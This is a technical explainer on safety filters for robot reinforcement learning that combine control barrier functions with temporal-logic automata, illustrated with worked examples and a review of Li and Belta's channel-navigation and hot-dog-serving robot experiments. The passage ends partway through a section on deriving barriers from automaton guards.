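# Safety filters for reinforcement learning built from temporal logic and control barrier functions

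## Learned policies, barrier functions and temporal logic

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots, drones and vehicles, where a bad trial can break the machine or injure a bystander. A safety filter sits between the learned controller and the machine. It passes on a proposed action unchanged if the action follows the safety rules, and otherwise substitutes the closest action that does.

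Since 2019 researchers have built such filters from two older tools. Temporal logic, a formal language from computer science, expresses rules about what must always hold, what must eventually happen, and what must come before what. Control barrier functions (CBFs), from control theory, enforce these rules by keeping the robot inside a set of safe states. Together they can give a mathematical guarantee, but only under assumptions about the robot and about uncontrolled agents, meaning the people, vehicles and other robots that share the space and whose actions the filter cannot choose.

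### Policies and exploration

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes (MDPs). Li and Belta (2019), in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*, define an MDP by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) and a reward r(s, a, s′). The transition function gives the probability density of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In robotics, the state and action sets are usually continuous, so a table cannot list all their members. A state might consist of a position and a heading, and an action of a forward speed and a turning speed.

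A policy is the learned rule that proposes an action in each state. It is trained to maximize the expected return, which is the sum of rewards averaged over many runs. The policy is usually a neural network. During training, it typically outputs a probability distribution over actions, from which the agent samples an action.

Actions are drawn at random because an agent that always took the action it currently rates highest would never discover a better one. The agent has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of those will be dangerous. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of how the robot moves, has no intrinsic guarantee.

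A penalty for collisions does not solve the problem, because the agent learns from it only after colliding. Li and Belta acknowledge that under their own reward, which penalises rule-breaking, the agent must enter forbidden states to learn to avoid them. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CBF-RL* that a policy that rarely collides also gets little signal about collisions, and so learns slowly from them. Training in simulation avoids accidents on real hardware, but no simulator matches the real robot exactly. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still describe safe exploration as a fundamental challenge that limits the use of reinforcement learning in the real world.

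A constrained MDP instead limits the expected total of safety costs. Schoellig and colleagues note that the guarantee then concerns averages or probabilities over the long run, so a single run may still be unsafe. A safety filter, by contrast, checks every action before the robot carries it out.

### Barrier functions

The filter must check whether the robot can remain safe, as well as whether its current position is permitted. For example, a cart at position 8 m that moves at 3 m/s towards a wall at 10 m and can brake at no more than 1 m/s² needs 4.5 m to stop but has only 2 m. It has broken no rule yet, but it will hit the wall whatever the controller does. Safety therefore depends on finding a set of states from which some available action always keeps the state inside the set. A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it.

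CBFs give a test for this that looks only at the present state and action. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory for control-affine systems, which have the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the action (written u in control theory and often a in reinforcement learning). The term f(x) is the motion without any input, and g(x) describes how the input changes that motion. Both may be complicated functions of the state, because "affine" refers only to u, which enters without squares or products of its components.

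A function h marks out the safe set as the states where h(x) ≥ 0, with the boundary at h(x) = 0. As the robot moves, h changes at the rate

ḣ = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u,

where ∇h is the gradient, the vector of slopes of h in each direction of the state space. In the 1940s Nagumo proved that the safe set is invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere on the boundary, provided the gradient does not vanish there. That is correct but awkward for a designer, since it places no restriction on the inside of the set. A robot could race up to the boundary and then have to stop dead. Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the set errs the other way, because the robot could never move closer to the boundary than it already is. The CBF condition lies between the two:

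ḣ ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary not at all. The function h is a CBF if, in every state of the region under study, at least one permitted action meets the condition.

Forward invariance follows easily when α is multiplication by a positive constant, also written α. If h falls no faster than αh, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so h never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above. Ames and colleagues prove the general case for controllers that vary smoothly enough with the state. They also prove the converse for closed and bounded safe sets, where h meets the CBF condition on the set if some controller keeps the system inside it. The condition also helps the system recover if noise or a modelling error pushes the state out of the set. Outside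 the set h is negative, so the condition forces h to rise and the state heads back.

Reinforcement learning runs in time steps, with a fresh random action at each, so the discrete version often fits it better. If x⁺ is the state one step after x, the condition becomes

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

Each step may use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining margin. After k steps, the margin is at least (1 − γ)^k times its initial value, so it stays nonnegative. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves the result in the same way, by applying the one-step bound repeatedly. A small γ keeps the robot well away from the boundary, as *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains, while γ = 1 requires only that the next state be in the set.

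### The filter as a projection

Write k for the action that the policy proposes. The filter of Ames and colleagues chooses the action u that solves

minimise ½‖u − k‖², subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear in u. Standard software solves such programs quickly. The permitted actions form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the solution replaces k with its projection, the nearest point in that half-space.

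With one constraint and no limits on the motors, a formula does the job of the software. Let b be the vector ∇h(x)·g(x) and let c = ∇h(x)·f(x) + α(h(x)), so that the constraint is b·u + c ≥ 0. Attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the constraint and set the derivative of ½‖u − k‖² − λ(b·u + c) with respect to u to zero. This gives u = k + λb, so any correction points along b, the direction in which the action raises h fastest. If b·k + c ≥ 0, the proposal already meets the constraint, λ is zero and u = k. If not, the solution lies on the edge of the half-space, where b·(k + λb) + c = 0, and hence λ = −(b·k + c)/‖b‖². One line covers both cases:

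u* = k + max(0, −(b·k + c)) b/‖b‖².

For example, a robot moves along a straight line towards a wall at 10. Its position is x, in metres, and the action is its velocity u, so f = 0 and g = 1. With h = 10 − x and α = 1, ḣ = −u and the CBF condition reduces to u ≤ 10 − x. If the policy always proposes a velocity of 3, the filter leaves it unchanged at x = 2, where the limit is 8. The filter reduces the velocity to 2 at x = 8 and to 0.5 at x = 9.5. The formula gives the same result at x = 8, where b = −1 and c = 2, so b·k + c = −1 and u* = 3 − 1 = 2. A robot that starts at x = 8 and drives at the limit has position 10 − 2e^(−t) after t seconds, so it approaches the wall without ever reaching it.

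The constant α sets how early the filter intervenes. At x = 8, α = 2 would give a limit of 4, so the proposed 3 would pass, while α = ½ would give a limit of 1.

The length of the time step matters because a real controller picks a velocity and holds it until the next step. If the robot at x = 8 holds a velocity of 2 for a tenth of a second, it reaches 8.2, and the margin shrinks from 2 to 1.8, as the discrete condition with γ = 0.1 permits. If it holds the same velocity for two seconds, it reaches 12, which is past the wall. For robots like this one, whose input is a velocity, Yang and colleagues prove that under the continuous condition, the margin after a step of length Δt is at least (1 − αΔt) times the old one, minus an error that shrinks faster than Δt. They consider steps of a hundredth of a second or less, which are typical of physics simulators, to be short enough for the continuous-time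 formula.

If the wall is replaced with a person at position y who walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the margin h = y − x changes at the rate ẏ − u, so the correct limit is u ≤ (y − x) + ẏ. At a distance of 2 m, the robot may drive at up to 1 m/s, rather than the 2 m/s allowed for a wall. Closer than 1 m, it has to back away. A filter that treats the person as a wall leaves out ẏ and still permits u ≤ y − x. If the robot starts 2 m away and drives at that limit, the gap closes in about 1.1 seconds, although the robot satisfies the filter's constraint throughout. The proof of forward invariance is correct, but it assumes that the person stands still. Every filter that deals with uncontrolled agents has to substitute something for ẏ, such as a measurement, a prediction or a worst case, and its guarantee holds only as far as that substitute is valid.

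In the same example, the limit is −0.5 when the robot is half a metre from the walking person. If the robot cannot reverse, no permitted action meets the constraint, and the optimisation problem is infeasible. Two constraints can also conflict, as when one person approaches from each side. A common remedy is to add a slack variable ε ≥ 0 that loosens the constraint, with a heavy penalty on ε to keep the loosening small. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems, which include these quadratic programs, a large enough linear penalty leads to violations only where the strict problem has no solution. With slack, the program always returns an action, but the action has no safety guarantee when the constraint has been loosened.

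The formula also becomes more complicated when there are several constraints. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) extends it to any number of constraints by dividing the state space into regions according to which constraints hold with equality at the solution, with a separate formula for each region. The number of possible regions grows combinatorially with the number of constraints, so the method keeps using one formula until a simple test detects that the state has left its region. This is useful for reinforcement learning, where training runs many simulated robots in parallel on graphics processors and solving a quadratic program for each robot at every step takes too much computation.

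All of this assumes a valid h, which can be hard to find, as the braking cart shows. Its action is an acceleration, so its state includes the velocity v, and the function h = 10 − x changes at the rate −v. The action does not appear in that rate, so b is zero and changing the action has no effect on the filter's condition. A function that accounts for the stopping distance, h = 10 − x − v²/2, works for this cart. At x = 8 and v = 3 its value is −2.5, which correctly places the cart outside the safe set, since it cannot stop before x = 10. Such a function is harder to write down for a robot arm or a walking robot. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes constructing a valid CBF for motors of limited strength as the main challenge, and using it afterwards as the easy part.

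### Temporal logic and robustness

A barrier describes one set of states to stay in, but tasks have more structure. Suppose the robot on the line must fetch a key, kept at positions up to 2, before entering a restricted stretch that begins at 6, and must then reach a loading bay that begins at 8. Position 7 is allowed only once the robot has the key.

Temporal logic can express this. It starts from predicates, which are conditions on the state in the form of inequalities, such as x ≥ 8. The ordinary connectives "not", "and" and "or" combine them, and temporal operators place them in time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give the standard definitions:

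- "Always", written G (for "globally"): G(x ≤ 10) means that the robot never passes the wall.
- "Eventually", written F (for "finally"): F(x ≥ 8) means that the robot reaches the bay at some time.
- "Until", written U: (x < 6) U (x ≤ 2) means that the robot stays short of the restricted stretch until it has reached the key, and that it does reach the key.

The formula for a whole task is called its specification. Operators can be nested. For example, GF p, "always eventually p", means that p happens infinitely often, which suits a patrol. G(p ⇒ F q) means that a response q eventually follows every request p.

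Knowing only whether a trajectory satisfies a formula gives a learning agent little feedback, so researchers often use robustness, a number that is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it doesn't. The robustness of a predicate is its margin, so x ≥ 8 has robustness x − 8 and x < 6 has robustness 6 − x. "Not" flips the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. "Always" takes the minimum over time because the formula must hold at every moment, while "eventually" takes the maximum because the formula only has to hold once.

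Suppose a trajectory has the positions 4, 1.5, 5 and 8.5. For G(x ≤ 10) the margins are 6, 8.5, 5 and 1.5, and the minimum is 1.5. For F(x ≥ 8) they are −4, −6.5, −3 and 0.5, and the maximum is 0.5. "Until" uses both a minimum and a maximum. For each moment at which the robot might count as having the key, the result is the lesser of the margin of x ≤ 2 at that moment and the smallest margin of x < 6 up to then. The four results are −2, 0.5, −3 and −6.5, and the maximum is 0.5. The whole task, with all three formulas joined by "and", has robustness min(1.5, 0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. The robot therefore still completes the task if every position shifts by less than half a metre in either direction.

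Using the minimum and maximum here has two drawbacks. The value depends on a single moment, so an improvement at any other moment doesn't change it, and the function has kinks that cause problems for gradient-based methods. Tumova and colleagues describe smooth approximations that tend to underestimate the value.

### From a formula to an automaton

Robustness looks back over a trajectory. A filter needs to know, at each moment, which parts of the task lie behind the robot and which rules apply now. A finite automaton supplies that memory. It has a small number of states and moves between them as predicates become true. The key-and-bay part of the task, F(x ≥ 8) ∧ ((x < 6) U (x ≤ 2)), where ∧ stands for "and", gives four states:

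| Automaton state | Situation | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| q₀, the start | No key yet | To q₁ if x ≤ 2; to the trap state if x ≥ 6 |
| q₁ | Has the key | To the accepting state if x ≥ 8 |
| Accepting state | Task complete | None |
| Trap state | Entered the stretch without the key | None |

If no condition applies, the automaton stays in its current state. The trajectory 4, 1.5, 5, 8.5 leads from q₀ through q₁ to the accepting state. The trajectory 4, 6.5 ends in the trap state, from which the automaton cannot reach the accepting state. Li and Belta add trap states explicitly to distinguish a formula that the robot has not yet satisfied from one that it can no longer satisfy.

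They also pair the robot's state with the automaton's state to make a larger MDP. The right action at position 5 depends on whether the robot has already visited the key, so the Markov property would fail if the state were the position alone. The automaton state records that visit, so the policy can choose an action from the current paired state without knowing the earlier history.

The kind of automaton a formula has depends on the logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes infinite sequences, and its formulas generally translate to Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton accepts a sequence if the run passes through accepting states infinitely often, which no finite experiment can confirm. Many robot tasks end, however, so two restricted forms of LTL can be used instead. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) explains the first, co-safe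 LTL, which allows "not" only directly in front of a predicate and drops "always". Any infinite sequence that satisfies a co-safe formula does so after finitely many steps, and an ordinary finite automaton can recognise when this happens. The wall rule G(x ≤ 10) is not co-safe because G means "always". A designer can add it to the filter as a separate, permanent barrier, or require it only until the task is complete.

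The second restriction, LTL on finite traces (LTLf), keeps all the operators but evaluates them on sequences that end. Every LTLf formula can be translated into a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying it (*Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, 2026). In the worst case, the translation takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula (*LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties*, 2023). Evaluating formulas on finite sequences also changes what some of them mean. For example, "always eventually at the charger" requires a robot to visit the charger infinitely often on an infinite sequence, but only to be there at the last step on a finite one.

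Signal temporal logic (STL) differs in a more basic way, because it describes real-valued signals in continuous time and its operators carry explicit time windows. For example, F with the window [0, 30], applied to x ≥ 8, means that the robot reaches the bay within 30 seconds. Robustness is built into STL, but STL lacks the convenient link to finite automata. Tumova and colleagues note that basic questions about it, such as whether a system can satisfy a given formula, are in general undecidable.

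### Not yet satisfied, and violated for good

After two steps, one robot has moved from 4 to 1.5 and has the key but has not reached the bay. Another has moved from 4 to 6.5, entering the restricted stretch without the key. Robustness for the full task, computed on these two steps alone, is −4 for the first robot and −2 for the second. The first robot has the lower score but can still succeed by driving to the bay. The second can raise its robustness to at most −0.5, because the minimum will always include the half metre by which it crossed the line. A filter therefore cannot use a negative robustness value on an unfinished trajectory to decide whether to intervene, but it can use the automaton, where only the second robot is in the trap state.

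Ames and colleagues trace the division between safety and liveness to Leslie Lamport, who introduced the notion of safety for computer programs in 1977. Safety means that bad things do not happen, and liveness means that good things eventually do. A finite stretch of behaviour is enough to break a safety requirement, and a barrier is suited to preventing such a violation. In state q₀ the robot must stay short of 6, a condition of the form h ≥ 0, so a designer can extract a barrier directly from the edge that leads to the trap state.

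A barrier function does much less to enforce "eventually". A robot that stays at position 4 forever never hits the wall or enters the trap state, but it also never fetches the key. A robot that stays safe but stops making progress is in deadlock, which a filter can cause by cancelling every move the policy proposes. Progress has to come from either the reward that trains the policy or a second kind of function. Tumova and colleagues use barrier functions for "always" and control Lyapunov functions for "eventually". Control Lyapunov functions measure the distance to a goal and force it to shrink. Tumova and colleagues also warn that the two constraints can contradict each other in the quadratic program, for example when the goal lies behind an obstacle.

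Deadlines blur the division. Without a deadline, a robot that has not reached the bay can always reach it later, but with a 30-second deadline it fails if it has not arrived when the time runs out. In practice, failure becomes certain earlier. For example, a robot at position 4 with a top speed of 1 m/s can no longer reach the bay in time if 3 seconds remain. A barrier that changes with time can therefore enforce a deadline by keeping the robot close enough to reach its goal in the time left.

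Agents outside the robot's control can also cause it to violate a safety requirement. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must visit two offices repeatedly, visit the break room at least once, and never be in the conference room while it is occupied. Only the last of these is a safety requirement, so it is the natural one to give to a filter. But if people walk in while the robot is crossing the empty conference room, the robot breaks the rule at once, and no action at that moment could prevent this. The filter would have to keep the robot out of the room beforehand, either because it predicted that people were coming or because it cautiously assumed that they might come at any time. Some methods assume the worst case and compute a shield, a set of permitted actions, as the winning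 strategy in a game against the other agents.

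## A simulated robot in a channel with moving obstacles (2019)

*A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning* (Li, Serlin and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work that combined barrier functions with reinforcement learning or with temporal logic, but not with both. Li and Belta presented an early system that combined all three in their March 2019 preprint. They tested it on one simulated robot that had to visit goals inside a channel while two obstacles moved nearby.

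### The task and the robot

The robot must visit goal 1 or goal 2, then goal 3, and must stay in the channel until it reaches goal 3. Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ mean that the robot is within a distance η of the centre of goal 1, 2 or 3, and let c₁ and c₂ mean that it is on the right side of each edge of the channel. With ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the specification is

(F g₁ ∨ F g₂) ∧ F g₃ ∧ (¬g₃ U (g₁ ∨ g₂)) ∧ ((c₁ ∧ c₂) U g₃).

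The diagonal channel is defined by the inequalities x − y + w > 0 and y − x + w > 0, so the robot is inside as long as x and y differ by less than w. The channel rule uses "until" because Li and Belta work in a co-safe logic, which has no "always", so the rule stops applying once the robot reaches goal 3. The formula does not include the obstacles.

The automaton for this formula resembles the one for the key and the loading bay. It has a start state, a state for "has visited goal 1 or 2", an accepting state and a trap state. Leaving the channel too soon or reaching goal 3 first leads to the trap state.

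The robot follows the unicycle model. It has a position (x, y) and a heading θ, and its actions are a forward speed v and a turning speed ω:

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = ω.

Li and Belta call this system uncontrollable, which is too strong, since the robot can reach any position and heading by manoeuvring, much as a driver parks a car. But it cannot move sideways, and ω does not appear in ẋ or ẏ. A barrier on the position of the robot's centre could therefore change only the forward speed. Li and Belta instead control a reference point a small distance ε ahead of the centre, which moves according to

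ẋ = v cos θ − εω sin θ, ẏ = v sin θ + εω cos θ.

Turning swings this point sideways, so the robot can give it any desired velocity by combining v and ω. For example, when the robot points along the channel (θ = 45°), the barrier h = x − y + w changes at the rate −√2 εω, so the filter can limit how fast the robot turns towards that edge. *RNBF* (2025) shifts the reference point of a wheeled robot called Fetch for the same reason. The shift reduces accuracy somewhat. In *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (2025), the shifted point converges exactly to the target, but the robot's centre ends up only within the offset distance of it. Similarly, a barrier that keeps the shifted point in the channel may leave the centre up to ε outside, so a careful designer would narrow the channel to compensate.

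The state has 14 dimensions: three for the robot's position and heading, six for the positions of the goals, four for the positions of the obstacles, and one for the automaton state. It does not include the obstacles' velocities, and the policy is a feed-forward network with no memory of earlier steps, so the policy has no direct information about where the obstacles are heading.

### Reward, guide and barriers from one automaton

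Li and Belta use the automaton to build the reward, to choose a target for a guiding function, and to choose the barriers.

The reward at each step is the smaller of two robustness values, both computed at the new state. The first is the margin for moving on to the next useful automaton state, and the second is the margin for staying out of the trap state, multiplied by a weight β. If η is 0.3 m, the nearer of goals 1 and 2 is 2 m away, and the channel inequalities hold with a margin of 0.4, the values are −1.7 and 0.4β, so the reward is −1.7. If the robot then crosses the edge of the channel and the channel margin falls to −0.1, the reward with β = 1 is still −1.7, because the distance to the goal is the larger shortfall. Crossing the edge lowers the reward only if β exceeds 17, so how strongly the reward discourages a violation depends on how β is tuned.

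The guiding function is a control Lyapunov function (CLF). This is a function V of the state that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and that some available action can always make fall fast enough. Ames and colleagues write the condition as V̇ ≤ −γ(V), where γ is strictly increasing and γ(0) = 0. Li and Belta use an exponential version. With s measured from the goal, it requires positive constants m, M and c such that

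m‖s‖² ≤ V(s) ≤ M‖s‖², and some action achieves V̇ ≤ −cV.

If the controller always picks such an action, then V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−ct), and the distance to the goal after t seconds is at most √(M/m) e^(−ct/2) times the initial distance. Unlike the barrier condition, this condition requires progress toward the goal at all times.

Li and Belta pick the goal by looking at the edges that leave the current automaton state, ignoring any that lead to the trap state, and taking the one whose condition is closest to being true. The target is the state that satisfies this condition by the widest margin, in practice the centre of a goal region, and V is the squared distance to this target. At the start, the guide therefore points to whichever of goals 1 and 2 is nearer.

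The barriers come from the edges into the trap state. They require the robot to stay between the two sides of the channel and, until it has visited goal 1 or 2, to keep a minimum distance from goal 3.

### The combined program

The robot carries out the sum of three actions, u = a_RL + a_CBF + a_CLF. The policy proposes a_RL, and a quadratic program then chooses the safety correction a_CBF and the guiding correction a_CLF:

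minimise ‖a_CBF‖² + ‖a_CLF‖² + Kδ, subject to

- ∇hᵢ·(f + gu) ≥ −αhᵢ for every barrier hᵢ,
- ∇V·(f + gu) ≤ −cV + δ,
- lower and upper limits on a_CBF and a_CLF.

Only the Lyapunov constraint has a slack variable, δ, so when it conflicts with a barrier constraint, the robot gives up progress to stay safe. Because K is about 10¹⁰, the program relaxes the Lyapunov constraint only when it conflicts with a barrier or with the limits on the corrections.

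The program also needs the condition δ ≥ 0, which Li and Belta do not state. Without it, a negative δ would lower the cost, and the program would drive the robot towards the goal as hard as the limits allow. The standard version in Ames and colleagues avoids this problem by using a squared penalty, pδ².

Li and Belta recommend wide limits for the safety correction, which has to prevail at the channel's edge, and narrow limits for the guide, so that the policy can override it. But the two corrections enter the constraints only as a sum, so the program as written can use the safety correction for guidance once the guide has reached its limit.

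This kind of program came from work on cars. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to adaptive cruise control. The Lyapunov function is the squared difference between the car's speed v and the desired speed, and the barrier is D − τv, where D is the gap to the car in front and τ is a minimum time gap. In simulation, the car reached its cruising speed of 22 m/s when the gap allowed and otherwise settled to the speed of the car in front.

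### Four ways to train

Li and Belta trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps from batches of recent runs. An episode lasted at most 200 steps, and each update used 5 trajectories, or up to 1,000 steps. The goals moved to new random positions between episodes and sometimes landed outside the channel. Leaving the channel or hitting an obstacle during training brought a penalty but did not end the episode. The algorithm stored the policy's proposed action for learning, rather than the corrected action.

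The experiment compared learning alone with learning that added the barrier, the guide, or both. In the 20 evaluation trials that followed, a collision ended the run. The barrier was on in every trial, even for agents that had trained without it.

| Training set-up | Early learning | Channel during training | Success with the barrier on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | Slower | Violations, becoming smaller | Lower |
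| With the barrier | Slower | No violations | Higher |
| With the guide | Faster, more erratic | Violations, with a sudden setback | Lower |
| With both | Faster, more erratic | No violations | Higher |

The theory predicts the observed absence of violations, since the program had an exact model of the robot and the channel did not move. The evidence for the other comparisons is weaker. With 20 trials, each trial changes the success rate by five percentage points. The spread around the learning curves comes from the 5 trajectories in each batch, so it does not show whether a second training run would give the same ranking.

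Still, adding a filter after training changes the problem the policy learned to solve, which plausibly explains the difference in evaluation. Agents trained without the barrier had sometimes learned to leave the channel to get round an obstacle or reach a goal. When the barrier blocked those routes, they tended to get stuck at the edge.

The guide helped early in training because it pulled the robot towards a goal before the policy had learned anything. However, it also made learning more erratic, and all four set-ups eventually reached a similar return. The guide did not account for the channel or the obstacles, so the policy had to learn to counteract it near them. The sudden setback in the table happened when the nearest goal lay outside the channel and the policy could not yet counteract the guide. Li and Belta suggest shrinking the guide's limits as training goes on. They also report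 that the weights and limits noticeably affected the final policy, and they list the burden of tuning them as a problem for future work.

Later work on walking robots avoids this conflict by moving the Lyapunov function into the reward, so that it adds no action of its own. *CLF-RL* (Li, Olkin and colleagues, 2025) rewards a policy for following a reference motion and for reducing V quickly. The method needs the function only during training, and on a Unitree G1 humanoid the resulting policy was more robust than one trained with a baseline reward. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the learning problem as an optimal control problem and proves that this kind of reward leads to exponentially stable controllers.

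### Stuck at the edge

Li and Belta also ran the guide and the barrier together without a learned policy. The guide sent the robot towards goal 2, but the barrier stopped it at the edge of the channel, where it stayed.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, explain this by showing that programs of this type can create resting points on the boundary of the safe set. For a robot that can move in any direction, as the shifted reference point can, these points lie where the gradients of V and h are parallel.

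Suppose goal 2 is 1 m beyond the edge. The guide pulls the robot to the edge, where the barrier removes the outward part of the pull, and the robot slides along the edge until it is directly opposite the goal. There the pull points straight outward, so the barrier cancels all of it. The program is still feasible, but its solution is for the robot to stand still, with δ = cV.

A small push would not free the robot, because the resting point attracts nearby trajectories. Reis and colleagues prove that this happens if the matrix H_V − kH_h is positive definite, where H_V and H_h contain the second derivatives of V and h, and k is the factor in ∇V = k∇h. Here H_h is zero because the edge is straight, and H_V is twice the identity matrix because V is the squared distance, so the condition always holds.

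A robot can get stuck even when it could reach the goal. In an example from Reis and colleagues, a round obstacle is in the way and V weights one direction six times as heavily as the other. Some trajectories then end at the obstacle, including one that starts far from it. They fix this by rotating V near the boundary, which steers the robot around the obstacle. That would not help in the channel if the goal region lay wholly outside, because the robot would have to choose the other goal.

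With all three components running, the robot started towards goal 2, but near the edge the learned policy turned it towards goal 1, and it finished the task. The reward drops at the moment of the turn because it depends on the distance to the nearer goal. A policy trained on the return of a whole episode can learn to accept that loss, whereas the quadratic program optimizes only for the current instant. Li and Belta add that training with the barrier alone could produce the same behaviour.

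However, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) point out in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* that the method enforces only safety during learning. Visits to the goals are not guaranteed because they depend on what the policy learns, and the logic cannot specify explicit time windows for them.

### Collisions outside the guarantee

In the same run without a policy, the robot also collided with the moving obstacles. Neither the guide nor the barrier had a model of how the obstacles moved. A barrier would have needed their velocities, as in the example of the person who walks towards the robot on the line. The cruise-control program's state includes the speed of the car in front, which determines how fast the gap changes. Li and Belta did not include the obstacles' velocities and left obstacle avoidance to the reward.

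The reward at every step included the distance to the nearer obstacle, multiplied by a weight. This term fell smoothly as the robot approached, with no sudden drop at the distance that counted as a collision, so a collision scored only slightly worse than a near miss. The agent also traded this distance against progress on the task. It learned to stay further away with training, but nothing ruled out a collision at any particular step.

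The channel barrier made it harder to avoid the obstacles. Agents trained without it kept farther from the obstacles because they could leave the channel. With the barrier on, the robot had to avoid them within the channel. It is unclear from the evaluation how often the robot collided with them, since collisions and timeouts both count as failures in the success rate.

*CBF-based Probabilistic Safe Navigation under Unknown Nonlinear Obstacle Dynamics* (2026) builds a barrier for obstacles whose motion is not known in advance, but its guarantee is probabilistic and its tests were run in simulation.

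## Two robot arms that cook and serve hot dogs (2019)

In December 2019, Li and Belta, with Zachary Serlin and Guang Yang, published a successor to the channel system and ran it on real robots. A Jaco arm grilled a sausage and assembled a hot dog, and a Baxter robot served it. The new system had no guiding Lyapunov function, so all progress on the task came from the learned policy. It also used a new rule to obtain the filter's barriers from the automaton. The rule has gaps, which appear in a small example from the same paper.

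### A region that is first forbidden and then a goal

In the example, a robot moves in the plane. Its state is its position p and its action is its velocity. It has to visit region A or region B and then region C, may not enter C before that, and must always avoid an obstacle D:

(F A ∨ F B) ∧ F C ∧ (¬C U (A ∨ B)) ∧ G ¬D.

Here A stands for the predicate ‖p − p_A‖ < d, which is true when the robot is within a distance d of the centre of A, and the other letters are defined the same way. The formula is written in truncated linear temporal logic, which describes finite runs. Unlike the co-safe logic of the channel experiment, this logic has an "always" operator, which here means "until the end of the run".

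Standard software turns the formula into an automaton. Each edge has a guard, which is a condition without temporal operators. The automaton follows the edge when the guard becomes true.

| From | To | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| q₀, the start | q₁, has visited A or B | (A ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬D) ∨ (B ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬D) |
| q₀ | Accepting state | (A ∧ C ∧ ¬D) ∨ (B ∧ C ∧ ¬D) |
| q₀ | Trap state | C ∨ D |
| q₁ | Accepting state | C ∧ ¬D |
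| q₁ | Trap state | D |

The filter has to keep the trap guards false. The method first puts each guard into disjunctive normal form, an "or" of clauses where each clause is an "and" of predicates or negated predicates. C ∨ D already has this form, with two clauses of one predicate each.

Suppose every region has a radius of 1 m, and the robot is 4 m from the centre of A, 6 m from that of B, 3 m from that of C and 5 m from that of D. C then has robustness 1 − 3 = −2, and D has 1 − 5 = −4. C is closer to being true, so the rule selects it and uses the negative of its robustness as the barrier, h = ‖p − p_C‖ − 1, which is positive outside C and equals 2 at the robot's position.

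The reward keeps only one of the two terms from the channel experiment, the margin for moving to the next useful automaton state. Here the margin for reaching A is −3, and it rises as the robot approaches A. The reward drops the term for the trap state because the filter now prevents transitions to that state.

At every step the filter solves for the smallest correction to the policy's action that satisfies the discrete barrier condition h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x). If the robot is 1.5 m from the centre of C, the margin h is 0.5 m. With γ = 0.2, the next margin must be at least 0.4 m, so the robot can move at most 10 cm closer. If the policy proposes a 30 cm step straight towards C, the filter shortens it by 20 cm.

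A robot that sets its own velocity can always meet this condition by standing still, since h then stays the same. The problem is therefore feasible as long as the regions do not move and the filter can cancel the policy's whole action. It is harder to solve than the continuous-time quadratic programs because the permitted next positions lie outside a disc and so form a nonconvex set. With several discs, a solver can return a correction that is not the smallest.

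When the robot enters A, the automaton moves to q₁, where only entering D leads to the trap state, so the filter drops the barrier around C and only keeps the robot out of D. The reward now encourages the robot to enter C.

A new barrier protects the robot only if its value is non-negative when the automaton switches states. This holds for D, which the robot has avoided so far. It fails in another example that Li and colleagues mention, where a robot must visit A, B and C in order without returning to any of them. Once the robot reaches A, the filter has to keep it out of A, but the robot is still inside. The automaton needs an extra state for "has reached A and not yet left it", because otherwise reaching A immediately breaks the rule against returning to it.

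### Too many predicates, too few clauses

A filter must keep every clause false to keep an "or" of clauses false, but one false predicate is enough to make a clause false. The rule of Li and colleagues instead applies only to the clause nearest to being true, and it negates every predicate in that clause that the robot can influence.

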